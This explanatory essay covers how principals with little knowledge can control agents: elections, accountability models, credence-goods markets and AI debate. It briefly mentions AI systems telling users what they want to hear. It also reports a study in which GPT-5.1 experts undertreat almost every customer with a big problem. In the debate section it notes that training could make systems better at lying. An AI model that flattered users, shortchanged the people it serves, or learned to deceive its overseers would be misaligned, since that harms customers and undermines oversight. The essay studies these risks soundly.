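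Mackie also argues that competitive elections are necessary for democracy but not sufficient, even if the aim is only to classify governments. Schumpeter says he doesn't define democracy by how many people may vote. By his definition, a country where rival leaders compete for the votes of a small minority could count as a democracy, which seems a serious flaw in a definition meant to be realistic.

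*Democracy Before, In, and After Schumpeter* (2017) accepts Schumpeter's attack on the common good, because people's preferences are too messy and too easily manipulated, but it doesn't accept his conclusion. It proposes that people may still exercise some control over government if democracy includes constitutional limits and ways to contest what the government does. That control depends on more than elections, so it doesn't show that selection alone gives people more control than Schumpeter thought.

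Ingham accepts nearly everything Schumpeter says about ignorant and suggestible voters but denies that Schumpeter's conclusion follows. He imagines an autocrat who can dismiss the head of the central bank at will but has no opinions about interest rates. If the autocrat wanted a particular rate, the banker would set it to keep the job. Ingham says the autocrat controls monetary policy even if he never forms a wish about it, just as a rider who lets a horse wander can still turn it when he likes. Similarly, the people control a policy area if the government would adopt any policy in it that was the people's will. For this purpose Ingham takes their will to be roughly the will of the majority, setting aside the problem that majorities can have circular preferences. The people must be able to form a will, but they needn't have formed one yet.

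He deals with manipulation in a similar way. Suppose an adviser can persuade the autocrat of anything about a policy's effects. The policy still depends on what the autocrat wants, which is why the adviser bothers to persuade him. But the autocrat may lose control over the results. Ingham compares the autocrat to an investor who knows nothing about finance and has a dishonest adviser. The investor decides what to buy, but the adviser's influence undermines the investor's control over when he can retire.

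Ingham accepts that a group able to make the public want whatever it chose would be the real ruler, but he doubts that party leaders have this much power. In an experiment by Bullock, US Republican voters became more supportive of expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, after reading an invented claim that their party supported it. Ingham suggests that voters treat a party's position as a clue to whether a policy fits their values. Leaders can sometimes exploit that trust, but voters would stop relying on the clue if leaders did so too often or too boldly. Rival parties also pull opinion in different directions. Ingham considers it a plausible conjecture that, where competition is real, some party will usually gain by opposing a policy that has no independent support.

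Ingham shows that ignorance doesn't rule out popular control, but not that voters have it. His autocrat can dismiss a banker over a single decision, whereas an electorate votes only every few years, on everything a government has done. The government may therefore be able to ignore the majority on many questions without losing office. Ingham concedes that the fear of dismissal may not work in practice. Even where it does, a principal who can't judge the work is like the investor, who gets the shares he asks for without knowing how they will affect his retirement.

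### Do voters blame governments for shark attacks?

Since Schumpeter, political scientists have used election returns to test how well voters judge. In July 1916, sharks killed four people in New Jersey within two weeks. President Woodrow Wilson, who was running for re-election that November, could have done very little to prevent the attacks. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, in work they later included in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), estimated that the attacks reduced his vote by about three percentage points in the state's beach counties. They call this *blind retrospection*: voters punish whoever is in office when life gets worse, without working out whether the government was to blame. They also found that the president's party lost votes after droughts and very wet periods, although the influenza pandemic of 1918 seemed to have no such effect. They suggest that voters punish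 the government only when they have some story, even a poor one, connecting it to their troubles.

For *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall collected data on every fatal shark attack in American history and on county election results from 1872 to 2012. They found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect became smaller and less certain when they made the comparison in other reasonable ways. They also ran the same kind of comparison in states and years with no shark attacks, and found that similar results were likely to turn up by chance. Achen and Bartels defended their finding in a reply, but a few coastal counties in one election are weak evidence, since voters there may have turned against Wilson for some other reason. The shark result is probably best set aside, but the evidence on droughts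 and floods has to be judged separately.

If Achen and Bartels are right that voters often punish bad luck, then voters distinguish good governments from bad ones less reliably, but still better than chance. In the earlier calculation, a judge whose impressions correlate with quality at 0.5 gains 0.28 standard deviations by choosing between two candidates. If luck adds random variation equal to a quarter of the variance in those impressions, the correlation falls to 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, and the gain falls to 0.25. The loss is larger if luck matters more. Errors that consistently favour one kind of candidate would be worse, since they can make the correlation negative.

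If Fowler and Hall are right, voters didn't make this particular mistake, but they may still choose badly for other reasons. Neither study measures whether the candidates voters elect govern better than those they reject would have.

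## Does the threat of dismissal steer an agent that cannot be directed?

Even voters who are bad at picking the better candidate might get better government from elections, because whoever wins knows that another election is coming. Manin and colleagues call this the accountability view of elections. Governments expect voters to judge them, so they choose policies they think voters will approve of. Political scientists call this *anticipated reactions*. Voters give no instructions and only have to notice how they have fared.

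The threat of dismissal could suit a principal who knows little. An instruction covers only what she foresaw, but an agent who expects her to judge results has a reason to use his own knowledge when something unexpected happens. Ferejohn (1986), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, takes this argument from the political scientist V. O. Key. In Ferejohn's model, voters ignore campaign promises, since nothing obliges the winner to keep them, and judge the incumbent on recent performance.

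### Why voters have to tolerate some self-dealing

*The Control of Politicians* (Barro 1973) was the first formal model of this idea. Its officeholder profits from public spending, for example by overpaying contractors who give him campaign contributions or a later job in return. He therefore wants to spend more than the public does. Voters can't stop him during his term, but they can set a spending limit and vote him out if he exceeds it.

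The limit on what a politician may take has to leave him better off in office than he would be elsewhere. Otherwise he loses nothing by leaving, and may as well take all he can before he goes. Acemoglu (2017), in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*, describes the main idea as giving the politician just enough for the threat of losing office to restrain him.

Suppose an official can take up to 100 in a term, and voters tolerate a smaller amount, r. Let d, the *discount factor*, be the value to him of a gain next term as a fraction of the same gain now. If d is 0.9, 100 next term is worth 90 now. Let p be the probability that voters detect it if he takes more than r. Assume that his salary is the same in office and out, that he can serve any number of terms, and that he never returns to office once dismissed.

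If he takes r every term and voters keep him, the whole stream is worth r/(1 − d) to him. If he takes 100 every term, he survives each election with probability 1 − p, and the stream is worth 100/(1 − d(1 − p)). He stays within the limit if that pays at least as well, so the smallest amount voters can tolerate is

r = 100(1 − d) / (1 − d(1 − p))

If d is 0.9 and voters see every excess, r is 10, because taking 10 a term forever is worth 100 to the official, the same amount he could grab before leaving. If voters notice only one excess in ten, he can expect to take 100 a term for ten terms before they catch him, and r rises to about 53.

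| Value of the next term to the agent (d) | Voters see every excess | Voters see half | Voters see one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 | 53 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 95 | 99 |

The bottom row shows an agent who cares little about the future, perhaps because he is about to retire or has a better job waiting. Voters have almost no influence over him, even if they see everything he does. Much the same is true of a patient and a surgeon the patient will need only once.

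In Barro's model, a principal can also change the strength of the threat through term length and pay. Longer terms weaken the threat because the punishment comes later. If a term lasts twice as long and the official's yearly impatience stays the same, d falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and he can keep 19% of the maximum instead of 10%. Higher pay strengthens the threat. In Barro's formula, a salary 5 above what the official could earn elsewhere lowers the tolerated take from 10 to 5.5. Barro therefore expects the public to pay officials more than is needed to fill the post.

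The chance of detection is harder to raise, since checking can take a voter more effort than the potential savings are worth. Manin and colleagues give the example of US sugar subsidies, which they say cost each person $5.75 a year and brought the industry $1.5 billion. The 61 senators who supported a sugar price subsidy had received an average of $13,473 from the industry's political action committee, compared with $1,461 for the 35 who opposed it. The industry may have given more to senators who already agreed with it, but few voters would spend an evening finding out to save $5.75 a year.

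### Bad luck and badly chosen standards

In the example so far, voters never dismiss an official who has behaved well. Real voters do, because, as Ramos (2023), in *Political Accountability Under Moral Hazard*, points out, they can't easily tell whether an economy is stagnating through mismanagement or through causes outside the politician's control. Let q be the probability that voters dismiss an official who stayed within the limit. The formula becomes

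r = 100(1 − d(1 − q)) / (1 − d(1 − p))

If d stays at 0.9 and voters catch half of all excesses, r is 18 when they never dismiss a well-behaved official and 35 when they dismiss one in ten. When they dismiss half of the well-behaved officials too, r is 100 and the threat has no effect, even though voters are dismissing half their governments. Control depends on how much more likely a bad official is to lose office than a good one. Achen and Bartels think voters punish governments for droughts, which would narrow that gap.

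Ferejohn's model includes this uncertainty. The official learns how favourable conditions are and then decides how hard to work. Voters see only the result, which is his effort multiplied by the conditions, and re-elect him if it reaches a standard they have set. Suppose conditions are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and keeping office is worth one unit of effort to him. If voters demand a result of 0.5, reaching it is worth the effort only when conditions are at least 0.5, so he does it half the time and the average result is 0.25. If they demand 0.8, he usually makes no effort, and the average is 0.16. If they demand only 0.2, he usually meets the standard but does no more than he has to, and the average is also 0.16.

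So even the best standard in this example leaves the official idle half the time, and voters can find it only if they know how hard his job is, which an ignorant principal doesn't. Gieczewski and Li (2023), in a comment also called *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, correct Ferejohn's view that voters should keep the standard constant. Voters do better with standards that become more lenient over time, because the prospect of easier terms later makes office worth more to the politician from the start, so he works harder early on.

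A divided electorate may have no control over the government. Suppose each of three regions re-elects the government only if its own share of public spending reaches a certain level. The government needs the support of only two, so it satisfies the two with the lowest demands and ignores the third. The third region then benefits from lowering its demand to replace one of the others, which lowers its own demand in turn. In Ferejohn's model, this continues until every region demands nothing and gets nothing. Voters can avoid this by judging the government on a common measure, such as the state of the whole economy, but they have to agree on the measure and resist inducements to abandon it.

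In Ferejohn's model, challengers' promises are worthless, but their availability alone gives voters leverage over the incumbent. He assumes that challengers don't collude with the incumbent. He also finds that voters have less control when there are only two parties, because a party that expects to return to office soon has less to fear from defeat. Whether a dismissed agent actually leaves is a separate problem.

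### What officials do when they can't run again

An official in his last permitted term has no election to fear, so in Barro's model he takes the full 100. If voters know that he will misbehave in his last term, they have no reason to elect him to it, so he gains nothing by behaving well in the term before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier term. Manin and colleagues conclude that a known limit on the number of terms stops voters from creating incentives at all, unless politicians care what voters think of them when they leave. Barro suggests that parties might help by offering other appointments to retiring politicians who have behaved well. Ferejohn avoids the problem by treating the competitors as parties that last indefinitely and have to find their own ways of keeping members in line during a last term. A pension that depends on good conduct might also deter misconduct in a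 last term.

Term limits also let researchers measure the effect of the threat of dismissal. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used federal audits of how Brazilian municipalities, chosen by lottery, had spent federal money. Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. Mayors in their first term, who could still seek re-election, misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their second, who could not.

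The auditors visited towns chosen by lottery, but whether a mayor was in a first or second term was not random. Second-term mayors have won twice, so they may be more experienced at stealing or at politics. Ferraz and Finan therefore also compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and still found a gap in corruption.

A reduction of 27% is real but far below the 90% in the most favourable case above. For an official with only two terms, who takes 100 in the second whatever happens, the tolerated amount in the first is 100(1 − dp). If d is 0.9, a 27% reduction corresponds to a p of 0.3. On this rough reading, taking the full amount would raise a mayor's chance of losing by 30 percentage points. The effect was larger in places with less access to information and a lower likelihood of judicial punishment, which the simple model doesn't predict. Perhaps journalists and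 courts elsewhere restrain mayors in both terms, so the election makes less difference there.

Voters re-elect mayors to a final term, which would make no sense if only the fear of dismissal kept mayors honest. Presumably they think some mayors are better than others. *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (2011), by Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, separates these two effects among US governors, whose term limits vary between states and over time. Two governors in their second term have both survived an election, so if only one can run again, a difference in how they govern suggests an effect of the threat. If both can run again but only one has already won re-election, a difference suggests selection or experience. Alt and his co-authors found both differences. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and the state's borrowing costs were lower, under governors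 who could run again and under governors who had won re-election. Not every voter necessarily wants lower taxes and spending, but the growth figures are encouraging.

### When a voter won't carry out her threat

If all politicians are alike, as Ferejohn assumes, the voter loses nothing by dismissing one, because his replacement will be just as good. She can therefore commit herself to any standard she likes. Fearon points out that this changes once politicians differ. A voter who looks ahead wants the better candidate for the next term, so she won't dismiss an official who broke the rules if he still looks better than his rival.

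Suppose half of all politicians are conscientious, and the incumbent's record makes voters 90% sure that he is one of them. Conscientious officials have a bad term 20% of the time, through bad luck, and selfish ones 80% of the time. After one bad term, the odds that he is conscientious fall from 9 to 1 to 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. A newcomer has only a 50% chance of being conscientious, so voters keep the incumbent. A selfish incumbent with this record can therefore take what he likes for one term and still be re-elected. After a second bad term, the probability that he is conscientious would fall to 36%, and voters would replace him.

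Choosing good agents and punishing bad conduct often require the same vote, since bad conduct is evidence of a bad agent. The two aims conflict when the agent's reputation is good enough to withstand some bad conduct, or when the alternatives are so poor that an agent can behave quite badly and still be the best choice available.

*Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) studies the threat of dismissal over a very long time. In its model, some politicians always work hard, while opportunists do so only when it benefits them. Each voter sees a noisy record of the incumbent's results and either keeps him or draws a replacement at random from the pool. If effort is only a small burden, results are informative and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even the opportunists always work hard. But there are also equilibria in which opportunists keep returning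 to office and shirking. Voters in these equilibria sometimes dismiss an incumbent with a good reputation because they expect an opportunist with that reputation to shirk. Which equilibrium a country ends up in depends on something like its political norms.

Oddly, the outcome is more certain when the threat of dismissal is too weak to keep opportunists working all the time. Every equilibrium then ends with a hard-working politician in office for good. Opportunists shirk and their records deteriorate, until voters expect less of them than of a random newcomer. A politician who always works has some chance of building a reputation so strong that voters never replace him. Voters who can't make opportunists work consistently may therefore still select a good politician, provided the pool contains some and they stay good. This may also take a very long time. In the earlier example of comparing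 two forecasters, a tester who saw one result every four years needed 224 years.

### When the agent knows better

Everything so far assumes that the agent is tempted to take too much or work too little. The threat of dismissal can also make a well-meaning agent do what he knows is wrong because the principal thinks it is right, which economists call *pandering*.

Suppose a town must choose between raising its river wall and restoring the marshes upstream. Voters think there is a 70% chance that the wall would protect the town better. The mayor knows which option is better. Half of all possible mayors want the best for the town, and the other half have friends who profit from the worse option, whichever that is. The next election will take place before a flood can show whether the mayor chose well.

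If every mayor followed his own aims, an honest one would choose the wall 70% of the time and a dishonest one 30% of the time. Voters who saw the wall go up would be 70% sure that their mayor was honest, and they would keep him. Voters who saw him restore the marshes would be only 30% sure, and would prefer a newcomer, who is 50% likely to be honest. An honest mayor who restores the marshes when they are the better choice therefore loses office, so if he cares enough about staying, he builds the wall instead. A dishonest mayor who wants to keep his job builds it too. The town then gets the wrong defences 30% of the time, and its voters learn nothing about whether their mayor is honest.

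The voters in this story draw the correct inference from what they can see, and each mayor responds sensibly to it. It would help if voters learned before the election which option was right, because they could then keep a mayor who chose correctly and dismiss one who didn't. A mayor who cares only about re-election will restore the marshes if voters are more likely than not to learn in time, and one who also cares about the town will accept somewhat worse odds. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) draws the same lesson from a model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, in which the popular choice carries a lower burden of proof. The advice to a politician is "When in doubt, do the popular thing" if voters are unlikely to find out which option was right.

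Pandering also depends on how close the race is. A politician who is far ahead can make an unpopular decision and still win, and one who is far behind has little to lose by it. Newswise's *Presidential Responsiveness in Election Year Politics* reports that Canes-Wrone and Shotts found this pattern among US presidents, who were most likely to take unpopular positions when their approval ratings were well above or well below average. Presidents also followed public opinion most closely as re-election approached. This fits the theory, though a president who follows opinion isn't necessarily pandering, since the public may be right.

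The threat of dismissal works less well the harder it is for the principal to check the agent's work. The principal delegates because the agent knows more, but the threat gives the agent a reason not to use that knowledge. A patient who is sure she needs antibiotics may leave a doctor who refuses them, and she may never learn that he was right. AI systems that tell users what they want to hear are a similar case.

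Maskin and Tirole conclude that some decisions should go to officials whom the public can't dismiss, such as judges. They think the case is strongest for technical decisions, where voters know little about the right course, would find it hard to learn more, and have to wait a long time to see the results. A principal who follows this advice gives up the power to punish an official, but also removes the official's incentive to pander to keep the job. She then depends entirely on having chosen well, because she can't dismiss an official who turns out to be bad.

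## Does competition protect customers who cannot check the work?

Customers can usually dismiss an agent much faster than voters can, but this protects them only if they can tell good work from bad. Smokers can judge the bad cigarette in Schumpeter's example by tasting it, but a driver who collects a repaired car often knows little more than that it runs.

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence goods* for such services in 1973. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, contrast these goods with clothes, which buyers can inspect before paying, and wine, which they can judge by drinking it. The buyer of a credence good may never learn whether she needed it, and sometimes can't tell what she got.

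Suppose a car is leaking coolant, and the driver doesn't know whether it needs a new gasket or a new radiator. The mechanic knows, and he can cheat her in three ways.

- *Overtreatment*: he replaces the radiator when a gasket would have stopped the leak.
- *Undertreatment*: he fits a gasket when the car needs a radiator.
- *Overcharging*: he fits a gasket and bills her for a radiator.

The driver will probably notice undertreatment, because the leak will come back. If the mechanic overtreats the car or overcharges her, the car still runs perfectly, and she may well recommend him to friends.

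### How a price list can keep a mechanic honest

In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer showed that prices alone can remove a mechanic's reason to cheat, even if the customer never learns anything about cars. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer list the conditions in *Credence goods in the literature* (2020). Customers must be alike, the mechanic must post his prices beforehand, and the customer must accept whatever repair he recommends. Also, either the mechanic must be required to solve the problem (*liability*), or the customer must be able to see which part was fitted, so that the mechanic can bill only for what he did (*verifiability*).

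Suppose half of all leaks need a gasket, which costs the mechanic 2, and the other half need a radiator, which costs him 6. A working car is worth 10 to the driver. If they don't do business, each can get 1.6 some other way. Prices are whole numbers.

With neither rule, the mechanic does best by always fitting a gasket and billing for a radiator. That fixes the car half the time, so his work is worth 5 to the driver on average, and the most she will pay is 3. At that price he earns 1, which is less than 1.6, so they don't trade.

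Under liability, the mechanic still bills for a radiator every time, but he has to fix the car, so the customer will pay up to 8. He has no reason to fit a radiator where a gasket would do, since the bill is the same and the gasket is cheaper. The customer therefore always gets the right repair, though she sometimes overpays for it.

Under verifiability, the mechanic's incentive to lie depends on his profit on each repair. If he charges 6 for a gasket and 8 for a radiator, he earns 4 on the gasket and only 2 on the radiator, so he will fit gaskets whatever the car needs. A driver who works this out will go elsewhere. If he charges 6 and 10, he earns 4 either way and gains nothing by lying. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that he then tells the truth. The driver pays 8 on average for a car worth 10 to her, and she can trust him because of his price list, but only if she knows what the parts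 cost him. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Hilger in which customers don't know experts' costs, and experts are not always honest.

If several mechanics compete, these prices should fall until the drivers get nearly all the gains. Competition also makes trade possible without either rule, because a mechanic who earns only 1 per car can make a living from several cars, although he still fits a gasket every time.

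### The 2011 experiment

Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions on 936 students, using the costs and values above. Each group of four sellers and four customers played 16 rounds for real money. The experimenters switched four features on or off, giving 16 versions of the market. Two of the features were liability and verifiability. With the third, *reputation*, customers could recognise a seller who had served them before, but they never learned how that seller had treated anyone else. With the fourth, *competition*, customers saw all four sellers' prices and chose a seller. Without it, they could only accept or refuse the seller assigned to them.

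The table gives the results without reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| | Neither rule | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded: assigned seller | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Customers who traded: choice of four | 73% | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Average price paid: assigned seller | 7.1 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 7.5 |
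| Average price paid: choice of four | 5.4 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Undertreatment when the problem was big: assigned seller | 53% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| Undertreatment when the problem was big: choice of four | 73% | 53% | impossible | impossible |
| Efficiency: assigned seller | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Efficiency: choice of four | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Customer's average profit: assigned seller | 1.0 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
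| Customer's average profit: choice of four | 1.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

Liability made by far the biggest difference. Competition lowered prices and raised trade everywhere, but with neither rule in place it did not improve efficiency, because sellers often gave customers too little treatment. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, though the rise may be chance. Those customers earned 1.2 on average, less than the 1.6 they would have received by staying out of the market. Choosing a seller was worth about 2.4 per round to customers when sellers were liable, but only about 0.2 when they were not.

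The one exception to this pattern came when customers could verify the treatment. Competition then raised efficiency from 16% to 34%, and adding reputation brought it to 46%, still only about half of what liability achieved without competition.

Reputation did little by itself. With neither rule in place and no competition, it raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62% of the cases where it was possible, but sellers undertreated customers just as often. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may have become too trusting because they could recognise a seller. Customers could also learn little from experience, since those with a small problem were satisfied whatever the seller did.

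Verifiability failed mainly because sellers didn't post price lists that gave them the same profit on both treatments. When they had no competitors, only about 4% of their lists did. The most common list, 6 and 8, would have split the gains equally if the seller had been honest, but it rewarded undertreatment. Even under equal-profit lists, which were predicted to produce honest treatment, about 40% of the customers who needed only the small treatment got the big one. A seller who charges 4 and 8, for example, earns 2 either way. If he treats a small problem honestly, the customer earns 6. If he overtreats it, the customer earns 2, the same as he does. Some sellers apparently preferred the equal outcome. Other sellers were more honest than they had to be. With neither rule and no competition, 27% gave the right treatment in every round.

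The experiment probably overstates how well liability works, because no seller could break the rule. Real courts have to establish what went wrong. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer point out, some diseases have no adequate treatment and recovery from others depends partly on luck, so a patient who stays ill may have had a good doctor. A repaired car may break down again for an unrelated reason, or because its owner neglected it. An expert who fears being sued after an uncertain diagnosis also has a reason to overtreat.

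### Taxis, laptops and garages

Experts outside the laboratory cheat quite often too. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review field experiments in which researchers posed as ordinary customers. In Athens, about 45% of taxi drivers took at least a short detour, and 11% charged more than the correct fare for the distance they drove. In a later experiment there, drivers overcharged passengers on 37% of rides when the passenger mentioned that their employer would pay, compared with 20% of other rides. Austrian computer repair shops charged about €70 on average for a repair, and over 80% more when they heard that an insurer would pay. Most of the extra charge was for parts the computer didn't need and hours the shop hadn't worked.

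Schneider (2012) took cars to mechanics in the United States, and more than half of the repairs they carried out were unnecessary. He told some mechanics that he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and others that he was about to leave. Those who thought he might become a regular customer charged about 37% less for diagnosis on average, but Schneider found no sign that they did better repairs. The mechanics seem to have competed for his business on the diagnosis fee because it was the only thing he could easily compare.

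Evidence is mixed on whether nearby rivals make experts more honest. In data from undercover visits to German garages, Rasch and Waibel found less fraud where there were more competitors within ten kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 recommended treatment. The number of other dentists nearby made no difference. Competitors were not randomly assigned in either study, so places with many may differ in other ways from places with few.

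Price competition can make cheating worse. In a laboratory experiment by Mimra and colleagues, sellers undertreated and overcharged customers more when they competed on price than when prices were fixed. Lower prices make a loyal customer less valuable, so a seller has less to lose by cheating her. Barro's argument for paying officials more than they could earn elsewhere rests on the same idea. A customer who always picks the cheapest expert therefore gives that expert less reason to treat her well.

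### When the customer wants leniency

Competition can also do harm by giving customers what they want. A driver usually wants her car to pass its emissions test, and she learns the result at once. If one garage is strict, she can try another next time. Bennett and co-authors (2013) found that competition made vehicle emissions testers more lenient.

The driver chooses the agent, but the test exists to protect other people, who breathe the exhaust and have no say in which garage she uses. Assigning each driver to a garage at random might work better than letting her choose. A strict garage would then lose no business, although a dishonest one could still take bribes.

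### When is a second opinion worth paying for?

A customer who doubts an expert can ask another one before she agrees. Since 2016, German patients have had a legal right to a free second opinion before certain operations that doctors tend to recommend too readily. Some Swiss insurers offer discounts of 10 to 15% to customers who promise to get a second opinion before certain surgeries.

It is fairly easy to work out when this pays. Suppose a gasket costs the driver £100 and a radiator £400, and that liability guarantees a working car either way. Half of leaking cars need a radiator. Mechanics tell the truth about those, but when a gasket would do, they say "radiator" with probability x. Among drivers who hear "radiator", a share x/(1 + x) need only a gasket, and a second mechanic will admit this with probability 1 − x. The average saving from asking him is

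£300 × x(1 − x)/(1 + x)

A second opinion saves nothing if mechanics never lie, because there is no lie to discover, or if they always lie, because the second mechanic will lie too. The saving is largest when mechanics lie about 41% of the time, and even then it is only £51. If the extra visit costs £40 in fees and lost time, it is worth making only when mechanics lie between 20% and 67% of the time.

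Second opinions can reduce fraud but can't eliminate it, because customers would stop paying for them if experts were always honest. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Sülzle and Wambach with this structure, which has three equilibria. In one, every expert lies and no customer checks. In the other two, experts lie just often enough that customers are unsure whether checking is worthwhile. In the example, x is 20% in one of these and 67% in the other. If the extra visit cost only £15, these values would move to about 6% and 89%. Cheaper second opinions therefore help a fairly honest market but may not help a very dishonest one.

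When Mimra and colleagues tested second opinions in the laboratory, overtreatment fell significantly. Efficiency rose only when a second opinion was cheap, because customers otherwise spent too much on checking. The threat of a second opinion did little in the Swiss dental study. When the patient mentioned that he had posted his X-ray on a website where dentists give free advice, 27% of dentists recommended unnecessary treatment, compared with 29% otherwise, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts may also respond by telling customers less. In a model by Alger and Salanié, they recommend the expensive treatment to everyone, because a customer who knew she had a small problem could shop around for a better price.

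Another remedy is to have one expert diagnose the problem and another get paid to fix it. In an earlier version of their paper, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) note that Wolinsky's 1993 paper emphasised that customers' ignorance might lead experts to specialise, and that his 1995 paper studied customers who gather several opinions. A garage that fits only gaskets has no reason to tell a driver she needs a radiator, since it would lose the job, but it may still fit a gasket that won't hold. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, which Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, splitting diagnosis from treatment cut overtreatment by 26% but increased undertreatment by 19%, and overall efficiency barely changed.

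### Language models as experts and customers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model from November 2025, play both the experts and the customers in a market almost identical to the one in the 2011 experiment. When the AI experts had no particular objective and there were no rules or reputations, they charged less than human sellers (4.7 against 5.4 on average). But they undertreated almost every customer with a big problem, while human sellers who also had competitors undertreated 73% of them.

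The AI customers didn't stop this. They entered the market once prices were low enough and paid little attention to what the experts stood to gain by cheating. Verifiability helped human customers who could choose between sellers, but among the AI agents without an objective, undertreatment remained at about 100%. Reputation raised customers' earnings when the experts had no stated objective. But when the experts were told to maximise their own payoff, it cut the earnings of a market's customers over 16 rounds from 160 to 55, below the 102 they would have earned by staying out.

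A single instruction changed the experts' behaviour far more than the customers did. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximise the combined payoff of both sides, undertreatment fell to about 6%. But these experts also set prices so low that they lost money, which no real business could do for long. The study covers one model and 15 simulated markets per condition, and newer models or other prompts might give different results.

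People seem to be more careful with AI experts than with human ones. In experiments reported in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), 66% of human customers were willing to use a human expert when no rule protected them, but only 44 to 50% were willing to use an AI expert (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model). Under a liability rule, the gap disappeared, and nearly 80% were willing to use either.

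Erlei also let human experts hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective. When customers couldn't see which objective an expert had chosen, 53% of them picked an AI that maximised the expert's own payoff, probably because it was cheaper. When they could see the objectives, only 11% did, and the share who picked an AI that maximised the combined payoff rose from 20% to 58%. Efficiency, measured as a share of the highest possible total income, rose from 52% to 74%. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, seeing the objectives showed customers something close to α, the agreement between the agent's aims and their own.

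They could rely on what they saw only because the experimenter guaranteed it was true. A company that sells an AI adviser could misstate the adviser's objective, or might not know exactly what objective training had produced. A customer who can't check the work usually can't check the company's description either. For liability to work, a court similarly has to be able to tell whether the work was good enough.

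A customer's choice can therefore bring prices down without outside help. To get honest treatment as well, she generally needs someone who can check what she can't, such as a court or an inspector. If the work is too difficult for them too, the expert's competitors may be the only people who can check it, and they have interests of their own.

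## How is an AI debate meant to let a weak judge choose correctly?

A customer who can't check an expert's work can still have a rival criticize it and see who is more convincing. AI debate applies this idea to two AI systems, in a game described by Irving and colleagues. Both systems answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so neither gains by going easy on its opponent.

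Developers let a system debate a copy of itself many times and adjust it after each verdict, so that it does more of what wins. People can't judge millions of debates, so Irving and colleagues suggest training another model to predict human verdicts and using it to judge most of the debates. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate, because it should have learnt to give answers it could defend in one.

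Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply that would change the judge's mind. Alice can't switch to Hawaii halfway through, since that would concede that Bali beat Alaska. The judge hears only one line of argument and never learns about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but that is enough to choose correctly if both sides always give their strongest reply.

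Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a system does best by telling the truth. Irving and colleagues say that only evidence can settle whether the claim holds in a particular setting. They hope that debate will raise r, the correlation in the earlier calculation between the judge's impressions and the truth. If lying is easier than refuting a lie in some field, r could be negative there, and training would then make systems better at lying.

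### What perfect debaters could prove

Irving and colleagues support their hope with a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a program can handle long questions, but not problems where every extra digit doubles the running time.

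If one system argues unopposed, this judge can settle problems in the class *NP*, where a "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check. For example, finding a factor of a huge number may be extremely hard, but the judge can check a proposed factor by dividing.

With two debaters who never miss the best argument, the judge can settle any problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win at Go when the number of turns is limited. The obvious proof would be far too long to read because it would have to cover every reply the opponent could make. But two perfect players can settle the question in a single game, and the judge only needs to know the rules and count the score. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved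 it.

A lone arguer can do more than the comparison with NP suggests. Shamir proved in 1992 that a judge can settle every problem in PSPACE with one arguer, if the judge may question it and choose some of the questions at random. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) that this works only for problems with an exact mathematical definition. It fails in general when some steps depend on human judgement, which nobody can write down as a program. Competition between two arguers avoids this problem, so a rival is most useful for the kind of question on which people want to supervise AI. A rival may not always be necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies ways to check computations that depend on human judgement with only one system.

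Irving and colleagues call their result an analogy, because no real system can argue perfectly.

### Finding one wrong step in a billion

Two bookkeepers have added up the same eight receipts. One says they come to £112 and the other says £102. You ask each for the running total after four receipts, and both say £50, so they disagree somewhere in the last four. After six receipts, one has £71 and the other £61. After five, both have £58. They therefore disagree about whether the sixth receipt is for £13 or £3, and you only have to check that one receipt.

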